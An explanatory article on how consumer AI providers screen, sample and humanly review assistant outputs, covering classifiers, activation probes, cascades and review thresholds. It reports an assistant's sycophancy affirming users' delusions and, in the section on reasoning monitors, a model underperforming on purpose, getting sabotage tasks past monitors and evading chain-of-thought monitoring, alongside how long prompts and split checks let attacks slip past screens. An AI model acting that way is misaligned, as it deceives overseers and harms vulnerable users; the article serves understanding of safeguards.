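# Automated screening, sampling and human review of consumer AI outputs

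## What is overseen, and why people read so little of it

Companies that offer AI assistants to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, oversee what people ask and what the assistants answer. Most of this work is automatic. Programs check each exchange (a prompt and its response) as it happens, other programs later look for patterns across exchanges, and staff read a small share of the cases. The companies want to prevent people from using their products for fraud, violence or abuse, catch harmful answers, and learn how often each occurs.

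### The arithmetic of scale

In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day across its free, paid, business and education plans, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact count for consumer plans alone of 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025, nearly six times the figure a year earlier. Each message normally gets one response, so these figures roughly equal the number of exchanges.

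The volume has almost certainly grown since. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI gave the 3 billion figure. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives more than 1 billion, and Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish news item from autumn 2026, gives the company's number as about 1.2 billion. If the average user still sent as many messages as in August 2025, the daily total would now be a little over 5 billion. Users may well send more, since OpenAI found that people in a sample of accounts opened since October 2025 sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Still, 5 billion is an extrapolation, so 3 billion is the safer number to use in calculations.

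A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each exchange and reads for a little over eight hours without a break would read 1,000 exchanges a day. Five thousand such reviewers would read 5 million, or one exchange in 600. Reading everything would take 3 million people, working every day of the year. Thirty seconds is also too short for any case that needs thought. A reviewer who has to read the surrounding conversation and check the account's earlier behaviour might need ten minutes. At that pace, the same 5,000 people would review 250,000 cases a day, or one exchange in 12,000.

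Privacy is another reason people read so little of this material. For their study of how people use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. No person read the messages. Software removed personal details, language models sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories.

### Harmful requests and bad answers

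An exchange can go wrong in two ways. The user may seek harm, for example by asking which garden products would kill a neighbour's dog without leaving a trace. Or the user may ask in good faith and get a bad answer. For example, a dog owner might ask whether cocoa mulch is poisonous to dogs and be told that it isn't, when it contains theobromine, the substance that makes chocolate poisonous to them. Refusing the owner's question because it contains the words "dog" and "poisonous" would also be a bad answer, though a less dangerous one.

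Most traffic resembles the dog owner's question. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT use consists of practical guidance, seeking information and writing. These users will probably report few bad answers. Strangers can see and report a post on a social network, but a chat usually has one reader, and other people can report it only if that reader shares it. The dog owner asked because she did not know the answer, so she is unlikely to spot the mistake, and if the dog falls ill some days later she may never connect the illness to the answer. The would-be poisoner will not report himself either, but his request, unlike the mulch question, contains suspicious wording that a program can look for, and a victim or the police may later have reason to contact the company.

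Users sometimes like bad answers. In 2025 ChatGPT became so agreeable that it affirmed some people's delusions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, says one of the first signs was a series of puzzling emails that delighted users sent to OpenAI's leaders that March. These users felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person did, and some believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. A complaints process would have counted these emails as praise. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

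The fifty cases journalists gathered show that such crises happen, but not how often. Finding the rate requires measuring across all users, and OpenAI published estimates of this kind later in the year. According to the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI estimated that in any given week 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures measure the users' condition, not how often the model answered them badly, so they cannot be compared with the fifty cases to work out how much harm goes unreported.

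### Measuring a screen

A screen is an automated check applied to all traffic or all traffic of a given kind. It marks some exchanges as possible violations, and each mark is called a flag. To see how well a screen does this, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 exchanges actually break a rule.

| | Breaks a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 950 | 952 |
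| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of exchanges that break a rule: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of true violations that the screen catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are true violations: 8 of 48, or about 17%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the screen wrongly flags: 40 of 990, or about 4%.

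Overall accuracy is a poor guide. This screen gets 958 of 1,000 right, while a screen that never flagged anything would get 990 right and catch nobody.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, because both concern false alarms. They have different denominators, and precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

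precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If only one exchange in 1,000 breaks a rule and the screen's error rates stay the same, precision falls from 17% to about 2%, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. At 3 billion exchanges a day, a 4% false positive rate produces about 120 million false flags daily, 24 times what the 5,000 reviewers could read at thirty seconds each. This is one reason to put further, more expensive screens between the first flag and a human reviewer.

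The table also includes a number that a provider does not normally have, the 2 missed violations among the 952 exchanges that nobody had any reason to look at. Without that number, the provider cannot calculate recall or prevalence. The standard remedy is to draw a random sample, in which each case has a known probability of selection, and use it to estimate rates across all traffic. The probabilities need not be equal. If a researcher samples conversations with equal probability and then picks one message at random from each, a message in a hundred-message conversation is a hundredth as likely to be chosen as a message that stands alone. Weights can correct for this if the researcher knows the probabilities.

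Weighting cannot make up for users whom the sample excludes entirely. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These choices are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but an estimate of misuse from the same sample would probably be too low because it omits the accounts that OpenAI had already banned.

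### The path of one exchange

The model itself may refuse to help the user who wants to kill the neighbour's dog, since both companies train their models to decline harmful requests. Separate checks run on the text whether or not the model refuses. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, completions (the model's answers) and uploads as what its automated tools examine. When they find a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and it may prevent the user from sharing the chat.

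Anthropic checks content with classifiers, programs that score how likely it is to fall in a category such as self-harm or weapons. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the Claude.ai service from May to December 2025, describes them as Claude models that the company has prompted or specially trained for this task. Several run at once during the conversation, each for a different type of harm. For uploaded images, Anthropic also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags something, the company can steer the answer elsewhere by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model. It stops the response entirely only in "a narrow set of cases".

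The user may word the question innocently enough to get an answer. Later analysis offers another chance to catch the problem, because it can cover more than one exchange. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. It uses this method for possible cyber misuse and for sessions in which Claude operates a computer, where each step may look harmless alone. The account's history can also change the meaning of a message. A question about garden chemicals is more worrying if the same person asked last week when the neighbour leaves for work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says of violence that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, is more concerning.

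Outputs can also come under review because someone outside the company reports them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists external notices and user reports alongside automated detection. Anthropic has a reporting channel for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online services handle illegal content.

A person may then read the case. OpenAI's two statements differ on how likely this is. In the April statement, OpenAI says trained staff assess an account or conversation "when" it is flagged, which suggests that someone reads every flagged case. In the May statement, it says the team "may review flagged content". The May wording fits the arithmetic better, unless the April statement refers only to flags that remain after a good deal of automatic filtering. Neither statement gives the number of reviewers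 or the share of flags they read. OpenAI has also described a special route for cases where users seem to be planning to harm others, which go to "a small team" with the authority to ban accounts.

According to the April statement, a reviewer looks at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may find a violation or a sign of coming violence, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases further, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

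OpenAI's penalties range from a warning to closing the account, with limits on sharing or product access in between. When choosing a penalty, it considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. When it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The user can appeal, and a successful appeal reverses the decision.

The cocoa mulch exchange goes through the same checks and probably triggers none of them. The owner broke no rule, her account is unremarkable, and she sends no report. Even if a reviewer saw the answer, there would be nobody to ban, and the fix would have to be made to the model. Anthropic says that when it detects harmful outputs, its safeguards team can work with the staff who train the model to change the reward models used in training (programs that score answers), or adjust the system prompt of a model already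 in use.

### Three purposes

This kind of oversight serves three purposes: stopping one output, acting on one account, and measuring how often something happens. Anthropic describes work on all three. A method must meet very different requirements for each purpose.

An output has to be stopped within a few seconds at most, which is too fast for a human reviewer, so an automated check has to run on every output and decide from what it has seen so far. It makes many mistakes, but they are often minor, since a user whose harmless question is blocked can usually rephrase it. Action against an account can wait a day or a month while evidence builds up. A mistake here may cut someone off from a service they rely on, so precision matters more than speed, and a ten-minute review by a person is worthwhile.

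A company can measure how often a fault occurs without making a decision about anyone. It needs a random sample and reasonably accurate labels, and the sample can be small. If 1% of exchanges have some fault, a simple random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 faulty ones, and the estimate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. Those 10,000 are one in 300,000 of a day's exchanges. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share of traffic it represents, so a company can learn a good deal about its product while reading almost none of its output. Rare faults are harder to measure. If one exchange in 100,000 has a fault, 30,000 faulty exchanges occur each day, but a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none.

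That same sample is useless for catching offenders, since any given violation has one chance in 300,000 of being in it. Hash matching is very good at stopping known images but doesn't show how many new ones are passing through. Counts of flags or bans are also poor measurements. If a provider lowers a classifier's threshold (the score above which it flags), the number of flags may double even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

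Human verdicts on flagged cases have a similar limit. They give the screen's precision, 8 in 48 in the table above, and let the company act on those eight violations. Adding reviewers to the same queue would not help the company measure the screen's recall, because the violations it missed are in the unflagged row.

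## Screening every exchange automatically

The number of violations in the unflagged row depends largely on what a screen can read and how much computing power the provider uses for it. Because a screen runs on every exchange, one that costs a tenth as much as the answer adds 10% to the cost of running the product. Providers therefore run cheap screens on every exchange and expensive ones only on the small share that the cheap ones pick out.

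### Five kinds of screen

The simplest screen is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that a program looks for in the text. It costs almost nothing to run, but it ignores meaning. A list containing "poison" flags both the dog owner's question about cocoa mulch and the request to kill the neighbour's dog, and it misses any request that doesn't use a listed word. Social media platforms interviewed for *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, said that the same word can mean very different things depending on how and when people use it.

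Hash matching repeats a decision that a person has already made about a file. Winder and colleagues write that on some platforms, software finds duplicates of content a moderator has reviewed and applies the same decision to them. Hash matching is of little use for chat, because the model generates a new answer each time and two long answers hardly ever match.

A trained classifier can take account of the whole text. To build one, staff label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier only approximates the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, without ever receiving the policy itself. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run but slow to change. If the company decides to start allowing questions about rat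 poison, somebody has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

Another option is to give a language model the written policy with each item it checks. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in October 2025, take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. Staff can change the rule by editing the policy text. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, called Safety Reasoner, and often launches a new model under strict policies that it adjusts as it learns the risks in practice. OpenAI recommends the method for new or changing harms, for subtle areas, and where too few examples exist to train a classifier. The drawback is that the method can need a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total.

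These models also make many mistakes. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of an internal test right, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The test is strict because the models applied several policies at once and an item counted as correct only if every label was right. A model with 93% accuracy on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For a stable and well-understood harm, this older method may be both more accurate and cheaper.

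An activation probe is far cheaper than any separate language model. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token they compute thousands of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next one. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

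score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The *x*'s are activations, the *w*'s and *b* come from training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Most of the computation goes into the activations, which the model has to compute anyway to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the version with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the version with 4 billion parameters as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

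A probe gives a score without an explanation, and it works for only one model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains and tunes its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model.

### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Assistants display an answer as the model produces it, so a screen that waits for the full answer may act too late. The screen that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic scores the prompt, then the growing answer in batches of tokens. It stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold.

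OpenAI's system for higher-risk uses adds a separate check when its activation classifiers indicate that the model may be about to produce something harmful. The display pauses during the check, and the answer then either resumes or ends. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore causes a short wait instead of a refusal.

Training a screen to judge an unfinished answer is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about garden chemicals, but only one goes on to explain how to kill a dog. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, since half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Many harmless answers would then get uncertain scores.

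Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot end an answer. They also gave each position *t* in the exchange its own weight in training:

weight at *t* = exp(*z*ₜ / *T*) / (sum of exp(*z*ₛ / *T*) over all positions *s*)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that position, and *T* controls how sharply the weights differ. Training depends mostly on the positions with high harm scores. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty if a high score comes later. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm brings a heavy penalty, which makes sense because one alarm ends the answer when the probe is in use.

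Some checks run in the background. OpenAI sometimes uses Safety Reasoner this way, so that the user gets the answer without delay and the company can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe, though by then the user may already have read or copied the text. For images and Sora 2 videos, OpenAI checks the output at successive steps of generation and can block unsafe results in real time.

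### A cascade with two thresholds

A screen with one threshold has to treat a score just above it as a violation and a score just below it as harmless, although it is least reliable there. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used two thresholds and gave the cases in between to a language model. This is a cascade, a series of screens in which a cheap one checks everything and passes only some cases to a costlier one. If *s* is the probe's score and τ₁ is the lower threshold, the rule is:

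| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| *s* ≤ τ₁ | Let the exchange through |
| τ₁ < *s* < τ₂ | Use the language model's verdict |
| *s* ≥ τ₂ | Flag the exchange |

If the probe costs *c* per exchange, the language model costs *m*, and a share *d* of exchanges falls between the thresholds, the average cost per exchange is *c* + *dm*. Moving the thresholds further apart raises *d* and the average cost. It also improves accuracy up to a point, but Kramár and colleagues found that sending even more exchanges to the language model made the results worse.

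The researchers tested the method on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to screen because attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. They set the thresholds by minimising a weighted error. Because attacks are rare, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions counted for much less.

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model Google released in 2025, with the probe they selected for further work, each working alone.

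| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks designed to avoid detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |

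The probe does remarkably well for a screen that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. But a weighted error of 2 or 3% understates how often the screens miss attacks. Both missed about one short attack in twelve, and the probe missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns.

Together, the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The study also describes a cascade that sent 8% of cases to Flash, which would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone if every prompt cost the same. The two cost figures may differ because they describe different thresholds, or because the cases sent to Flash were mostly short. Either way, the saving is large. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the error bars for most settings overlap. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well a probe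 would detect a harmful answer.

### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

Kramár and colleagues trained two of the older designs on short prompts only, then tested them on harmful requests placed inside very long prompts. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

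The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +4, while harmless tokens each score −1. With 50 harmless tokens around the request, the average is +2.3 and the screen flags the prompt. With 900,000 harmless tokens, roughly the size of the long prompts in the study, the average is almost exactly −1, and the screen misses the request even though it is just as harmful.

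The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. In the example, the highest window scores +4 no matter how long the prompt is. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer text offers more chances for one. Some probes that relied on the single highest-scoring token caught every long attack but also flagged 44% or even 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of them. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its misses to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

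Language models can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks. A provider therefore cannot assume that a language model in the expensive stage of a cascade will handle long conversations well.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what is allowed. One classifier checked prompts and another checked answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

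An answer may be hard to judge without its question. "Yes, fifty grams should be enough" is fine if the user asked about butter for a cake, but alarming if he asked about poison for a neighbour's dog. People trying to get past the safeguards had exploited the separation between the check on prompts and the check on answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt.

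To compare designs, the researchers had people search for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
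|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute than the separate checks. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one and let the rest through. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

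In the production system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Unlike the probe in the Gemini cascade, it cannot refuse anything alone, because a high score only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. The final decision combines the raw scores of the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Together, the probe and the classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. They tend to make different mistakes, probably because the probe uses Claude's activations and the classifier uses the text.

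A false alarm from the probe uses only some extra computing, so the provider can set the probe's threshold low and catch more violations. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe flagged ended in a refusal. But an exchange that never reaches the threshold is not checked again, so the whole cascade cannot have higher recall than the probe.

The production system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that running it on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would require roughly 1% more computing.

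Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals in December 2025 by running the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the first generation. At 3 billion exchanges a day, those rates would mean 1.5 million and 11.4 million refusals. However, most of that improvement did not come from the new design. Their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage cascade without a probe refused less than the production system. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the figure in the paper includes correct refusals. The two rates are probably close, because few people ask Claude for dangerous information such as how to make a nerve agent.

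The search for jailbreaks in the production system took about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. It found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is a good result, but a single vulnerability gives only a rough estimate of the rate. At the last generation's rate, the same number of attempts would be expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who is looking. Paid testers found none in the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

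### Recall in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe a cascade that scans all conversations for cybersecurity risks and biological or chemical weapons risks. Fast classifiers first determine whether the content concerns either area. If it does, a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard categorizes the response and blocks it if the risk is high. Because the fast classifiers detect topics, they also send harmless biology homework to the reasoner. Anthropic's probe detects signs of harm, so it should flag less of this homework.

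For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. It built the test sets from difficult cases, so recall on more obvious violations may be higher. In biology, checks on prompts caught 87.7% and checks on answers caught 89.7%. If the two kinds of check failed independently, together they would miss about 1% of cases. The system as a whole missed 5%, which suggests that both tend to miss the same cases.

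OpenAI did not report precision alongside these figures. It said that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading model in that family, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. A tenfold rise in blocking could come from better recall, more false alarms or both. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users, and it let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

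SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures reflect both the model's own refusals and blocks by the screens.

These figures allow an estimate of precision, the share of refusals that are correct, if one assumes a prevalence. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be 1.7% for Astra and 6.2% for Sol. Astra lets through about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones. Ordinary questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than SecureBio's test questions, so the real precision may be higher. Whether blocking more harmful requests justifies the extra wrong refusals depends on the harm. It may well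 do so for biological weapons, since a student whose question is refused can look elsewhere.

### Where screens fail

These screens usually look for categories such as weapons, self-harm and cyberattacks, and the wrong answer about cocoa mulch fits none of them. A provider could write a policy against false statements about poisons and have a language model apply it. But that model would need correct information about cocoa mulch, and a model from the same company may well make the same error as the assistant.

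Automated screens can miss new kinds of harm even when the answer is plainly bad. Before 2025, few people would have thought to train a classifier to detect an assistant affirming a user's delusions. Once a company recognises such a problem, it can write a policy and have a language model apply it without waiting for thousands of labelled examples. But to recognise the problem, someone has to look at traffic that the existing screens have passed.

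Screens may also work less well in some languages. On a translated general-knowledge exam, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 85% of questions correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that the exam does not directly measure how well the model classifies content, but a model that handles Yoruba poorly in an exam will probably also make more mistakes when it applies a policy to a Yoruba conversation.

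Missing context is harder to fix with a better classifier. The results for attacks over several turns show that even a whole conversation can be difficult to judge, and some harm becomes visible only across several conversations. Other relevant facts never appear in the text. A security engineer testing her employer's network and an attacker trying to break into it may send the same prompt, and the screen cannot check which of them has permission. OpenAI partly addresses this with access programmes that loosen restrictions for vetted professionals.

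A screen's performance also changes as the traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their probes on kinds of data they had not used to set the thresholds. One linear probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, although the team had chosen its threshold mainly to avoid false alarms. A provider that relied on its original test results would not notice such a failure. Winder and colleagues found that platforms have moderators and outside experts label samples of live content to monitor their classifiers.

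Determined attackers can still get past the safeguards in some areas. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI had given the testers help that real attackers lack, including the exact policy wording, the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before deciding) and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own automated searches found some that helped with developing exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations for these.

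### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A model that runs code or uses a browser for a user can do damage that nobody asked for, such as deleting files. With Astra, OpenAI began using a monitor for such behaviour in public products, having already used it internally. The monitor checks the model's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. The model doesn't wait for the monitor to check each step, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may also miss some misbehaviour.

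Such a monitor depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, and in 2026 that reasoning became less informative. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that under such instructions the recall of a monitor reading only the chain of thought fell from nearly 100% to below 11%. That figure appears to come from the tests of deliberate underperformance, not from ordinary use.

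OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in innocent-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but a model whose reasoning reveals less could also get fewer flags for the same behaviour. The comparison is less convincing because monitoring became harder at the same time.

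Monitors that read a model's internal states were in a stronger position in December 2026, at least against misuse. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all added such monitors, called probes, to the safeguards of major models, and a probe can work even when the model doesn't write down any of its reasoning. Probes learn from large sets of labelled examples, which companies can collect or generate for requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Examples of a model secretly working against its user are much harder to collect, and a probe trained on staged examples may not recognise real cases.

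## Deciding which cases go to a person

Even a very accurate screen produces more flags than people can read. Suppose a provider handles 1 billion exchanges a day, 10,000 of them are violations, and its screen has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. That false positive rate is lower than either the probe or the language model achieved on ordinary prompts in the Gemini study. The screen catches 9,000 violations but also flags about 1 million harmless exchanges.

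A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Reading every flag would take about 5,000 reviewers, each of whom would find fewer than two violations a day. The provider therefore adds a second automatic stage that keeps 95% of the true flags and drops 99% of the false ones.

| | After the screen | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 9,000 | 8,550 |
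| False flags | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| All flags | about 1,009,000 | about 18,550 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 46% |
| Share of all violations caught | 90% | 85.5% |
| Reviewers needed | about 5,000 | 93 |

The second stage drops about 990,000 flags, which saves the work of more than 4,900 people. Only 450 of those flags are violations, so a reviewer reading them would find one every eleven days on average.

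The saving depends heavily on the second stage dropping 99% of the false flags. If it dropped only 95%, the provider would need 293 reviewers. Staff should measure this rate on flagged exchanges, not on ordinary traffic, because the first stage has already wrongly flagged every harmless exchange that reaches the second.

### When a review is worth its cost

In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide and hand a case over. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's verdict is wrong, *L* the cost of that error and *c* the cost of a review. If the machine decides, the expected cost is *pL*. If a person decides, and the person is always right, the cost is *c*. The provider should therefore send the case to a person when

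*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

Under Chow's reject rule, if a review costs $1 and an error costs $50, a person should see every verdict that has more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

Missing a violation and punishing a harmless user usually have different costs. Let *q* be the probability that the exchange is a violation, *M* the cost of missing one and *A* the cost of acting against a harmless user. Letting the exchange through costs *qM* on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *q*)*A*. A person should see the case if even the cheaper choice costs more than a review, which happens when

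*c*/*M* < *q* < 1 − *c*/*A*.

With *c* = $1, *M* = $100 and *A* = $20, reviewers get the cases with a probability between 1% and 95%. The machine lets through cases below that range and acts on those above it. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar system where software may remove posts that almost certainly break the rules and ranks less certain ones for people to review.

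The exact probability doesn't matter outside the review band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which either type of error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.2. Any probability above 0.8, whether 0.88 or 0.96, then leads to the same automatic decision. The band disappears if the loss from a review is half the loss from an error, because a coin toss would then have the same expected loss as a review.

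Among the 990,000 flags that the second stage dropped, about one in 2,200 is a violation. Reading them all is worthwhile only if catching one violation justifies more than 2,200 reviews. That is rarely true of spam, but it may well be true of a planned shooting, so a provider needs different thresholds for different harms.

Many of these costs are hard to put in dollars, so a provider can set the number of cases its staff can read, or the highest error rate it will accept among the decisions left to the machine. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The provider ranks cases by the expected cost of the machine's error and sends those above a cut-off to people. With 50 reviewers instead of 93, it would send the top 10,000 of the 18,550 cases.

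The rule's main weakness is that it needs true probabilities, while a classifier provides only estimates. Suppose a model estimates a 1% chance of error for each case in a group but is wrong on 10% of them. With a 2% threshold, none of these cases go to a reviewer, although each has an expected error cost of $5 and a review costs $1. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn against using Chow's rule with estimated scores. They prefer a method that sets the threshold from the classifier's true and false positive rates on test data.

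### Whether the person would do better

Reviewers make mistakes too. If *h* is the probability that the person gets this case wrong, the provider should send it when

(*p* − *h*)*L* > *c*.

This approach, called learning to defer, can give a very different answer from Chow's rule. Suppose an error costs $50, and the chance of being wrong about whether cocoa mulch is safe for dogs is 20% for the model, 30% for a general moderator and 1% for a vet. Chow's rule sends the case to the moderator, who is more likely than the model to be wrong. Learning to defer sends it to the vet if the vet charges less than $9.50, and otherwise leaves it with the model.

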